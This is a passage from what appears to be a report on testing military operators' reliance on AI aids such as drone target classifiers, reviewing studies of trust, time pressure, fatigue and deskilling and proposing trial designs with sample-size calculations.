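A later experiment did find a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores.

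Kahn and colleagues report lower raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, because their totals also include trials in which the advice was right.

Those totals cause a bigger problem for the other main result, that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials on which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier trials each, with AI advice on four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with advice. Only about half of these should have contradicted the first answer, yet the analysis includes 516 trials. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many trials on which cadets kept a correct answer after the AI had agreed with it.

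This probably affects the cadets' figure more than the civilians'. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, so the AI would have confirmed more right answers for the cadets. The cadets may in fact have rejected right advice less often than the civilians did. The evidence that they over-relied less is stronger, but the experiment can't show whether military training also reduces under-reliance.

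Kahn and colleagues accept that their comparison of cadets and civilians can't establish that training caused the difference in over-reliance. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. About 45% of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit, and they may have been unusually interested.

A larger study found that serving personnel were reluctant to follow AI advice. "Black Box Warfare", whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions. The researchers found strong evidence of this reluctance, known as algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

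An operator may be right to reject a strike recommendation that is probably correct if a wrong strike would kill many civilians, so reluctance to approve a strike isn't necessarily under-reliance. Reduced aversion to recommendations shows better judgement only if people still reject the wrong ones.

Both studies suggest that military users don't automatically defer to AI. This is compatible with the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which wrong cues misled most participants. The cadets had a guide that showed them the right answer, while Baker's participants were searching in low light. How hard the advice is to check may matter as much as who checks it.

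### Surveys of officers' trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and they included many of the people who will decide how the services adopt AI. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

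The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 for some of these features.

| Feature | Level | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | Moderate | 0.59 |
| | Maximum | 0.70 |
| **Autonomy** | Full | 0.59 |
| | Shared with a human | 0.68 |
| **Civilian deaths** | Highest number | 0.47 |

Officers also trusted the technology more when it was internationally regulated, but whether adversaries had adopted it made little difference. Lushenko concludes that military personnel will not necessarily trust AI, even in a hierarchy where people are used to following orders.

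These results could help a program decide what to tell commanders about a classifier, but they don't predict how an operator will use it. Even the link between trust and approval is weak. Lushenko (2023) reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve the use of AI they don't trust.

### What could change reliance

In the comparison of cadets and young civilians, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, despite the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found for experience with AI. General knowledge of AI may affect how willing people are to take advice without making them much better at spotting bad advice. Skill at the task could matter more. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got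 none right.

Age and rank are hard to separate because both rise with experience in a military. Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, though his sample was mainly senior officers. He also cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers, who may be more or less prone to over-reliance. Neither American study tested junior enlisted personnel, though they might well be the ones checking a classifier's labels.

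Habits of obedience could make operators over-rely on an aid their commander has praised. Lushenko notes that military leaders set the norms for adopting technology, so some operators may pretend to trust it for their superiors. The same habits could help if the unit's procedures require operators to check every label and they do so. Kahn and colleagues add that standard procedures might call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants. Retraining individual operators wouldn't correct those procedures.

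How an aid's testing is described also affects how much people rely on it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid or analyst was said to have undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was said to be still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the description was no guide to its accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Testers should give participants the same briefing that operators will get in service, because a more cautious one could raise the rate at which participants catch the aid's errors.

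Reservists and line units (the ordinary units that will use the equipment) may differ in other ways. A reservist might use AI every day in a civilian job but operate the drone system only a few days a month. Unlike a group of volunteers assembled for a test, a line unit has established routines and divides work among people who know one another.

### From a vignette to a mission

The vignettes (short written scenarios) in Lushenko's survey stated the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths, which an operator wouldn't know when a label appeared. His respondents judged a whole technology, whereas a drone operator judges one output at a time, often with other work waiting. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

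The aircraft task is closer to using an aid because it records what people do with advice. But participants must record their own answer first, so the task can't detect those who would otherwise have stopped checking or measure omission errors. The whole survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, too little time for complacency to develop, and a wrong answer had no consequences.

The Israeli replica reproduces the real system's display and functions, so tests with it are better evidence about that system, but participants knew that no one would die because of their answers.

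### How much a small trial can show

Military trials of an aid may have only a few dozen operators, and the number of people can overstate the amount of evidence. Members of one crew share training, habits and a leader, so their results tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this as the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between crews. For *N* operators in crews of *m*, the effective sample size is

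*N* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If 40 operators work in crews of four and the correlation between crewmates' results is 0.3, the trial is about as informative as one with 21 unrelated operators (40 ÷ [1 + 3 × 0.3] ≈ 21). If each operator sees one wrong label and 60% catch it, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, rather than the 15 or so given by a calculation that ignores the crews.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The effective sample size would be about 31 if the correlation were 0.1, and 16 if it were 0.5. Testers can estimate the correlation from their own results, though ten crews will give only a rough estimate.

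Repeated decisions by one person create the same problem. An operator who misses one wrong label is more likely to miss the next. Kahn and colleagues allowed for this by grouping each participant's decisions when they calculated the uncertainty in their regression. If ten operators each see 20 wrong labels and the correlation within each person is 0.3, the 200 decisions are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. Showing the same ten people more labels can never raise that above about 33. Twenty operators who each see ten wrong labels also make 200 decisions, but these are equivalent to about 54 independent ones.

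Small trials are especially easy to misread when nothing goes wrong. Suppose operators catch all 20 wrong labels in 20 independent trials. If the true rate of over-reliance is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 14%. Testers would need 59 independent trials without an error to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. If the 20 trials came from five crews of four, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within a crew, the upper limit would rise from 14% to roughly 25%.

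These must all be trials with a wrong label, which an accurate classifier rarely produces unless testers plant them.

### The case for small expert samples

Testers have good reasons for using few people. Trained operators are often deployed or preparing to deploy, and if a crew leaves for a week of testing, its unit loses a week of work. If the imagery is classified, only people with the right clearance can see it. Simulators, aircraft and test ranges are also expensive.

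A small sample of the people who will use the aid can also be more informative than a large sample of other people. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for differences between the people tested and the eventual users. Judging by the West Point results, even a very large survey of young civilians would have overestimated the cadets' rate of over-reliance by a factor of about two.

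Small trials are good at finding common faults. If a confusing display would cause trouble for 30% of operators, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten unrelated operators will have trouble with it. A program can reasonably use ten experts to improve a display during development, but not to show that over-reliance is rare.

Testers can get more information from a fixed number of operators by drawing them from several units. Forty operators from one squadron may all have learned the same checking routine, and data from that squadron alone can't show how much other squadrons differ. Testers should also include both new and experienced operators, in roughly the proportions found in service, and report each group's results separately before combining them.

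Reports should explain how participants came to take part. Kahn and colleagues, for example, state that 529 cadets were invited and 236 completed the survey. A military trial could report how many operators were eligible, who chose the participants and how many dropped out. Readers could then take it into account if a commander had sent the unit's best crew.

Pooling results across trials can partly make up for the shortage of participants. Three trials with 20 independent wrong labels each, all of them caught, would reduce the upper limit on over-reliance from 14% to about 5%. The trials would need the same software version, similar errors and the same definition of a caught error. If the developer updates the classifier between trials, testers should analyse the trials separately first.

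## Tests under stress, fatigue and time pressure

A trial with the right operators can still mislead if they are rested, unhurried and safe. In combat, the same people may have seconds to judge a label, under fire and after days of poor sleep. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that demanding conditions leave people fewer mental resources for deciding whether to rely on an aid, so they fall back on intuition. It's hard to predict whether this will make them rely on the aid more or less. A hurried operator may confirm every label because there is no time to look, or ignore the labels because reading them adds work. A tired operator may check more carefully for fear of making a mistake. Experiments have found some evidence for each reaction.

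### Time pressure

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid of high or low reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when its reliability was low. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might correct under-reliance on very reliable aids.

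The earlier formula for team accuracy shows how the same change in behaviour can raise or lower it. Suppose unhurried operators accept 85% of right labels and reject 50% of wrong ones, while hurried operators accept 97% and reject 15%. With a classifier that is 95% accurate, hurrying raises the team's accuracy from 83% to 93%. With one that is 60% accurate, it lowers the team's accuracy from 71% to 64%. The two groups are equally accurate when the classifier is about 74% accurate. A program that hurried its operators on purpose would therefore depend on the classifier staying accurate in the field.

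Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but didn't offset the harm from time pressure. The convoy experiment paused the simulation while participants read the agent's reasons, so its results may not hold when operators have to read and decide quickly.

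Time pressure may also lead people to use automation more without changing how they solve problems. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) describes a simulated planning task in which people matched missiles to missions and the timing requirements changed near the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly.

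The timing of advice may matter as much as the deadline. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people identified targets from a virtual drone in poor light, with 2.5 seconds for each answer. One AI aid coloured the targeting marker immediately and was right 78% of the time. The other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the aid was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the fast aid and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay let people form their own view before the cue appeared.

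The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the slow aid was also more accurate. Each participant did about 150 trials with each aid, so the slow aid gave only about 15 wrong cues, compared with about 33 from the fast one. Some people may also have answered before the slow cue appeared. The paper describes workload inconsistently, as high throughout in one place and as alternating between low and high in another. The result is a good reason to test delayed advice, but a program can't use it to set the length of the delay.

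### Fatigue

In 2011 Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that students checked an aid more when tired, rather than less, using the same life-support simulation as in the experiments on complacency. Each of 32 engineering students worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students working by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 working at night.

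The extra care slowed the students' responses to a secondary task at night, and they reported more effort. Reichenbach and colleagues suggested that people may compensate this way mainly when their overall workload is fairly low. A tired drone operator watching three video feeds might have no effort to spare for checking.

More checking doesn't always catch more errors. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested people at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. without keeping anyone up all night. The 5 a.m. group monitored the life-support system more before the aid's first failure, but diagnostic accuracy on that failure averaged only 17%, with no significant difference between the groups. In a separate test with several simultaneous tasks, people noticed 64% of red warning lights at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m., and the drop appeared only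 when the main tracking task was hard. Testers who score only the most important task could miss such a drop.

Fatigue can also come from long, dull work. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, an aid marked enemy tanks and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the students confirmed or changed the recommendation. They confirmed fewer recommendations over time, especially when the aid was only 60% accurate, although Wohleber had expected them to depend on it more as they tired. Evaluating the aid may have felt like an extra task, so tired students may have ignored it to save effort. An earlier version of the simulation with a much heavier workload also discouraged use of the aid.

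With the 60% aid, accuracy on the strike task was fairly stable for the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Participants could see on the map that the mission was nearly over, which may have prompted a final effort. A 45-minute test would have missed the decline.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested people much closer to the eventual users. Thirty-six active-duty personnel, all trained for the job, searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. An aid circled possible targets and behaved the same way throughout.

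| Session with the aid | Right cues rejected | Wrong cues accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rested (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.)** | 21.7% | 26.8% |
| **12:30 a.m.** | 17.4% | 21.2% |
| **7 a.m. the next day** | 19.4% | 23.1% |

Neither rate changed reliably, and participants found about 80% of the main targets in every session. But their trust in the aid fell, and their confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. By the last session they were more confident in their false alarms than when rested. In service, operators' confidence ratings help determine which assets are sent to confirm or neutralise a threat, so less reliable ratings could harm the mission even if detection holds steady.

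Smith and colleagues suggest that the aid helped people maintain their performance, but the experiment can't establish this. Nobody worked without the aid while tired, and when participants were rested the aid made no clear difference to how many targets they found. The tired sessions also always came last, so practice may have hidden some effect of fatigue.

The Army's aeromedical laboratory found hints of a different pattern, in which tired operators' trust depended more on how accurate their aid was. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified drone operators in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours. Half had a target-identification aid that was 90% accurate, and half had one that was 70% accurate. Among operators who reported the most fatigue, trust scores were 5.0 points higher for the more accurate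 aid, compared with 0.4 points higher among the least tired. But dividing 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, and the two standard trust questionnaires showed no overall difference between the aids.

Studies of sustained operations indicate how tired operators may be, although they didn't test AI aids. U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *DOD Highlights Research to Tackle Warfighter Fatigue* (2024) estimates that two-thirds of US service members don't get enough sleep. *Soldiers "Drunk" with Fatigue* (2003) reports an Army study of elite troops in gruelling exercises, including Navy SEALs who slept for one hour in 73. On one quick-decision test, average errors rose from one or two to more than 15. UT Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) describes an experiment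 with 49 West Point cadets in which moderate sleep loss impaired a fast, accurate way of sorting things into categories. Operators use a similar skill to recognise vehicles, so a tired operator might judge an AI's label less accurately even when checking it more carefully.

### Creating stress and confirming it

Testers can create stress by sending ten vehicles at once after a quiet spell, adding noise, or threatening a consequence such as showing the scores to a commander. Virtual reality can surround the operator with a simulated attack, and a field exercise can add a live opposing force that is trying to win. Each method can change something besides stress. For example, loud noise may drown out radio messages, so a drop in performance might only show that operators couldn't hear them.

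Testers need to confirm that people were stressed, preferably with measures other than task performance. In their 2025 drone experiment, Baker and colleagues used low light to raise workload and confirmed the effect by showing that people responded more slowly and less accurately. This is good evidence that the task became harder, but it doesn't establish that people were stressed, because a hard task isn't necessarily stressful.

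Ratings can distinguish boredom from stress. Wohleber used a questionnaire that measures engagement, distress and worry separately. Engagement fell sharply over the two hours while distress didn't rise, so the students were probably bored rather than stressed.

Heart rate responds within seconds, which helps testers link a reaction to a particular event. Cortisol, a stress hormone measurable in saliva, typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event, so it is better suited to measuring stress across a whole session than the reaction to a single wrong label. Cortisol also falls during the day, so testers should compare samples taken at the same hour.

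A short reaction-time test is a useful check on self-reported fatigue. In *Predictive Detection of Cognitive Degradation in Operational Environments Using Wearable Sensors*, Saxon, Boberg and colleagues followed 93 soldiers through exercises against a resident opposing force at the Army's National Training Center. The soldiers slept an average of 5.2 hours a night. On 53% of the days when a soldier's reactions were unusually slow, the soldier didn't report being unusually sleepy. That is close to what chance would produce, because the study compared each rating with the soldier's own median. Still, a sleepiness rating improved the researchers' predictions of slow days more than any sensor they added, so testers should collect both ratings and reaction times.

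### Limits on what testers can do

Research rules restrict how much pressure testers can apply. Wilson's study qualified for an exemption that covers "benign" interventions, which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect. A test that badly frightens people or keeps them awake all night needs fuller ethical review. Smith's participants had approval from their officer in charge, gave their own consent and could withdraw at any time. The researchers made sure someone alert took them home.

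Willing participants are hard to find. None of Wilson's operators would take part on their one free day each week, so the study had no well-rested comparison group. Smith's team paid each participant $525 and had to discard five people's data because it couldn't confirm that they had stayed awake. Tests in real aircraft or vehicles add the risk that an exhausted operator will cause an accident.

No ethical test can make operators believe that a wrong answer may get them killed. Testers can't apply a standard correction for this, because they don't know whether fear of death makes people defer to an aid or distrust it.

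### A graded test

A practical compromise is to plant the same kinds of wrong label at several levels of pressure and see at which level the operators' behaviour changes. The drone team could use four levels.

| Level | Conditions | Evidence that pressure rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | Rested, 30 seconds per label, no other duties | Baseline for every measure |
| **Hurried** | 10 seconds per label | Missed deadlines and ratings of time pressure |
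| **Hurried and busy** | The same, with radio calls and a second video feed | Slower radio replies, higher heart rate |
| **Hurried, busy and tired** | The same, after a night without sleep | Slower reactions, higher sleepiness ratings |

Each session would use 100 labels on recorded footage, ten of them wrong. A new vehicle would appear every 30 seconds at all four levels to keep the sessions equally long. At the higher levels, its label would vanish after ten seconds. Testers need four equally difficult sets of footage and should vary which set goes with which level. A second group should do all four sessions in calm conditions, on the same schedule, so that testers can measure the effect of practice. A third group should go through all four levels without the classifier. Everyone should know the rules for stopping, and a medical monitor should be able to end a session.

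The unaided group matters because pressure can increase both over-reliance on the aid and the benefit of having it. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate. Calm operators accept 92% of right labels and reject 60% of wrong ones, so the team is right 89% of the time. Hurried and busy operators accept 97% and reject 30%, so the team is right 90% of the time, but they accept 70 wrong labels per thousand vehicles instead of 40. If unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 65% under the same pressure, the classifier's benefit grows from 9 percentage points to 25. Switching it off under pressure would be a mistake, though a second check on the most dangerous labels might be worthwhile.

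With 20 operators in the main group and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's decisions, the margin of error for the catch rate would be about 13 percentage points at each level. The test could then detect a collapse in checking but not a slight decline. A program that can test only two levels should choose the calm one and the one closest to its expected mission, although the results won't show which kind of pressure caused any difference.

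### Missing evidence on military operators

Smith's and Wilson's experiments are rare tests of serving personnel who were tired and had an aid. Neither deliberately combined lack of sleep with a short deadline for each decision, although crews in combat may well face both. Both tested people individually, so they can't show whether members of a tired crew divide the checking or each assume someone else has done it. Smith also banned caffeine, which tired operators in service would probably use.

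The time-pressure results come mostly from simulated tasks with civilian participants, and the aids gave simple cues or recommendations. It is therefore uncertain how a tired intelligence analyst would treat a long language-model summary, which takes minutes rather than seconds to check.

Longer studies of deployed operators are feasible. *Cognitive Performance Analysis of Deployed US Army Unmanned Aerial Surveillance Operators* followed nine soldiers through a 90-day deployment and collected sleep, physiological and cognitive test data. If researchers added a short session every few weeks using recorded footage with planted labeling errors, they could begin to measure how reliance changes as operators get tired, without putting wrong labels into a live mission.

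## Tests of what happens when the aid fails or is taken away

A drone classifier can fail mid-mission because an enemy jams its data link or a software update goes wrong. The operator then has to notice the failure, take over the labelling, and still label well enough to be useful. These are separate problems. An analyst with ten years' experience may take half an hour to notice that the labels have gone wrong, while a newcomer may notice at once but never have learned to tell a tank from a truck in poor light. An alarm would help the analyst and practice would help the newcomer, so program staff can't tell which to fund if a test records only the mission's outcome.

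### Taking over from outside the loop

Manzey and colleagues describe "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as a loss of situation awareness and manual skill, which can cause trouble when an operator has to resume manual control. The loss of awareness can happen within a single session. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that applies an expert's rules. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was low most likely because people had shifted from working out the answer to passively receiving it. The amount of control people kept made a large difference.

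For example, a drone operator who has spent an hour confirming labels may not know that two vehicles left the convoy five minutes ago. Practice in recognising vehicles wouldn't supply that information.

One remedy is to leave part of the job with the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a military-style simulation in which the computer found and identified targets. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot kept control of weapon release than under full automation. Faster responses should help an operator notice a failure, but they don't show that the operator would recover from one.

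### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The "degree of automation" (DOA) rises as an aid takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or does more within a stage.

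The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the ranks, on a scale from −1 to +1. Degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down completely and people had to work by hand. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29).

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared information aids with decision aids, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for the return to manual work. But only two of the six measured the return to manual work, and both used the life-support simulation from Manzey's research group, so the −0.90 is weak evidence about other systems.

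The meta-analysis found no level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks. Designers had hoped to avoid this trade-off with intermediate levels, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes these as a way to keep operators involved.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack model on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support didn't significantly worsen their handling of a fault, and it improved their scores on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

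Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the computer support, and that an aid that keeps working may well help operators deal with a broken valve. They also object that the questions used to measure awareness were about which readings were important rather than what the readings were, that eight crews per condition may be too few, and that the study did not measure routine performance. The operators themselves also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

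The first objection is the most serious, because it means the experiment tested a different kind of failure. The reply doesn't show that the trade-off holds for experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is an open question. The closest military evidence among the 18 experiments, a 2009 drone-routing study of Air Force personnel new to the task, also doesn't fit the model, because routine performance was worse with more automation.

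Jamieson and Skraaning argued earlier that it is impractical to predict performance in a complex system from general data of this kind. A program can avoid that dispute by testing its own classifier in two versions, one that highlights vehicles and one that labels them as hostile, and switching each off without warning.

### Which skills fade

Operators can regain awareness of the situation within minutes of taking over, but they need practice to recover a lost skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

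The 16 pilots could still fly by hand mostly well. Without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes during arrival. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and only one made no navigation errors. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

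Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the old radio equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that navigation skills fade when pilots stop following what the computer is doing.

The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But its results match those of a 1971 study, cited by Casner and colleagues, that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. Those pilots could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track position had deteriorated. By analogy, a drone operator might still recognise a tank after a year of using the classifier but be out of practice at deciding which road to search next.

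### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on AI aids comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for spotting polyps and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the aid arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 examinations done without the aid.

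Other changes could explain some or all of this drop. Because Poland had suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from the waiting list in the second period and did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. The mix of patients also changed, although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had initially been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even with the aid on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had the aid. Either the doctors' own performance had declined by more than the aid improved it, or something else had lowered both rates.

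Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested the doctors may just have changed their habits. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this Polish study.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had an AI aid, 31.5% while they used it, and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. The aid helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but once it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly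 better or worse than before.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because a drop from 28.3% to about 23% for experienced doctors is within the margin of error. Inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect of using it may be temporary. This matters for military tests because a crew that loses its classifier for an afternoon is more like the Polish doctors, while a unit that has to work without one for months is more like the Norwegians. Neither study can provide a rate of skill loss for drone operators, and comparable public data on military operators using AI aids are hard to find.

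### Silent partial failures

A partial failure can be much harder to notice than a total one. If every label disappears from the screen, the operator knows immediately that the classifier has failed, but after a partial failure the display still looks normal. A delayed feed may show vehicles where they were two minutes ago. Jamming may shift the positions shown on the display without removing the vehicles from it. Drift, a gradual change in the data the classifier receives, may make it less accurate as summer turns to autumn.

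Such a fault can do more harm than a complete outage. Suppose a new vehicle appears every 30 seconds and the classifier's accuracy falls to 60%. If the operator confirms every label and doesn't notice the fault for 40 minutes, 32 of the 80 reports will be wrong. If the classifier had shut down instead, an operator who needed two minutes to take over and then labelled 80% of the remaining vehicles correctly would have missed four vehicles and made about 15 wrong reports.

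Small drops in accuracy are hard to detect even for an attentive operator. A classifier that is 90% accurate has about a 2% chance of making ten or more errors in 50 labels. If its accuracy falls to 80%, that chance rises to 56%. An operator who recognised every error but waited for ten before suspecting a fault would miss the drop 44% of the time after 50 labels, or 25 minutes' work. Software that checks incoming data for changes may detect the problem sooner.

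Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a good response either. Casner and colleagues secretly gave their pilots three instrument faults and disabled the usual warnings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Suffered the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow altimeter** | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
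| **Wrong heading** | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| **Wrong airspeed on every display** | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

With the slow altimeter, every pilot noticed a problem, but 12 still followed the faulty reading. All five who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because the cockpit had no correct airspeed reading. Jamming might similarly corrupt every position on a drone operator's display. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their airline's regular training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

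### Reverting to a safer mode

The Department of Defense's operational test manual requires test organisations to support monitoring of AI systems in service. Its examples include automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a way to return to an earlier version or a "safer mode" if performance becomes a problem. Testers must also make it possible to detect data drift in good time, and use simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. One of the department's ethical principles for AI is that systems should be "governable", which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

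These provisions deal mainly with the machine and set no limit on how long a crew may take to recover. A mode that is safer for the software may be harder for the operator. If the drone system reacts to drift by hiding all its labels, the operator suddenly has to identify every vehicle by hand. Going back to last year's classifier could also cause errors that newer operators have never seen. Testers should therefore treat each automatic reversion as a failure in its own right and measure how the crew copes with it.

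### A degraded-mode test

The drone team could test all three problems with recorded footage, known correct labels and the operators' normal radio duties.

1. **Baseline:** Before training on the classifier, every operator labels a set of footage by hand.
2. **Aided use:** Testers randomly assign some operators to use the classifier in their normal work and others to continue without it. If every unit needs the classifier, the second group can use it too but practise by hand each month.
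3. **Unannounced failures:** After a few weeks, operators with the classifier do several simulated missions. In one, the labels fall two minutes behind the video. In another, the classifier starts to mislabel trucks. In a third, all the labels disappear. Some missions have no failure, to reveal operators who switch the classifier off needlessly.
4. **Fresh manual start:** On another day, all the operators label a new, equally difficult set of footage by hand from the beginning.
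5. **Repeat:** Everyone does steps 3 and 4 again after six months, with different footage and new kinds of partial failure. The operators without the classifier do only step 4.

Testers would record four results for each failure:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| **Time to detection** | From the start of the fault until the operator reports it or stops using the affected labels |
| **Time to recovery** | From detection until the operator's accuracy returns to his or her usual level by hand |
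| **Errors** | Wrong, late and missing reports from the start of the fault until recovery |
| **Mission result** | For example, whether the convoy received a warning about each hostile vehicle in time |

Some operators may never notice a partial failure. If four out of ten miss it and testers average the detection times of the other six, the result will look far too good. Testers can avoid this by reporting the share of all operators who noticed within 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

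Having operators start a fresh session by hand separates lost skill from the difficulty of taking over. Suppose operators label 80% of vehicles correctly at baseline. Six months later they score 74% when they start by hand, but only 62% in the ten minutes after the classifier fails. Of the 18-point drop, 6 points are a decline in unaided performance and 12 come from taking over in the middle of a mission. If the group without the classifier has also fallen to 77%, only about 3 of the 6 points are due to using it. More manual practice would do little to reduce the 12-point loss from taking over, but a display that summarised the last five minutes might help.

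### Deciding which skills to keep

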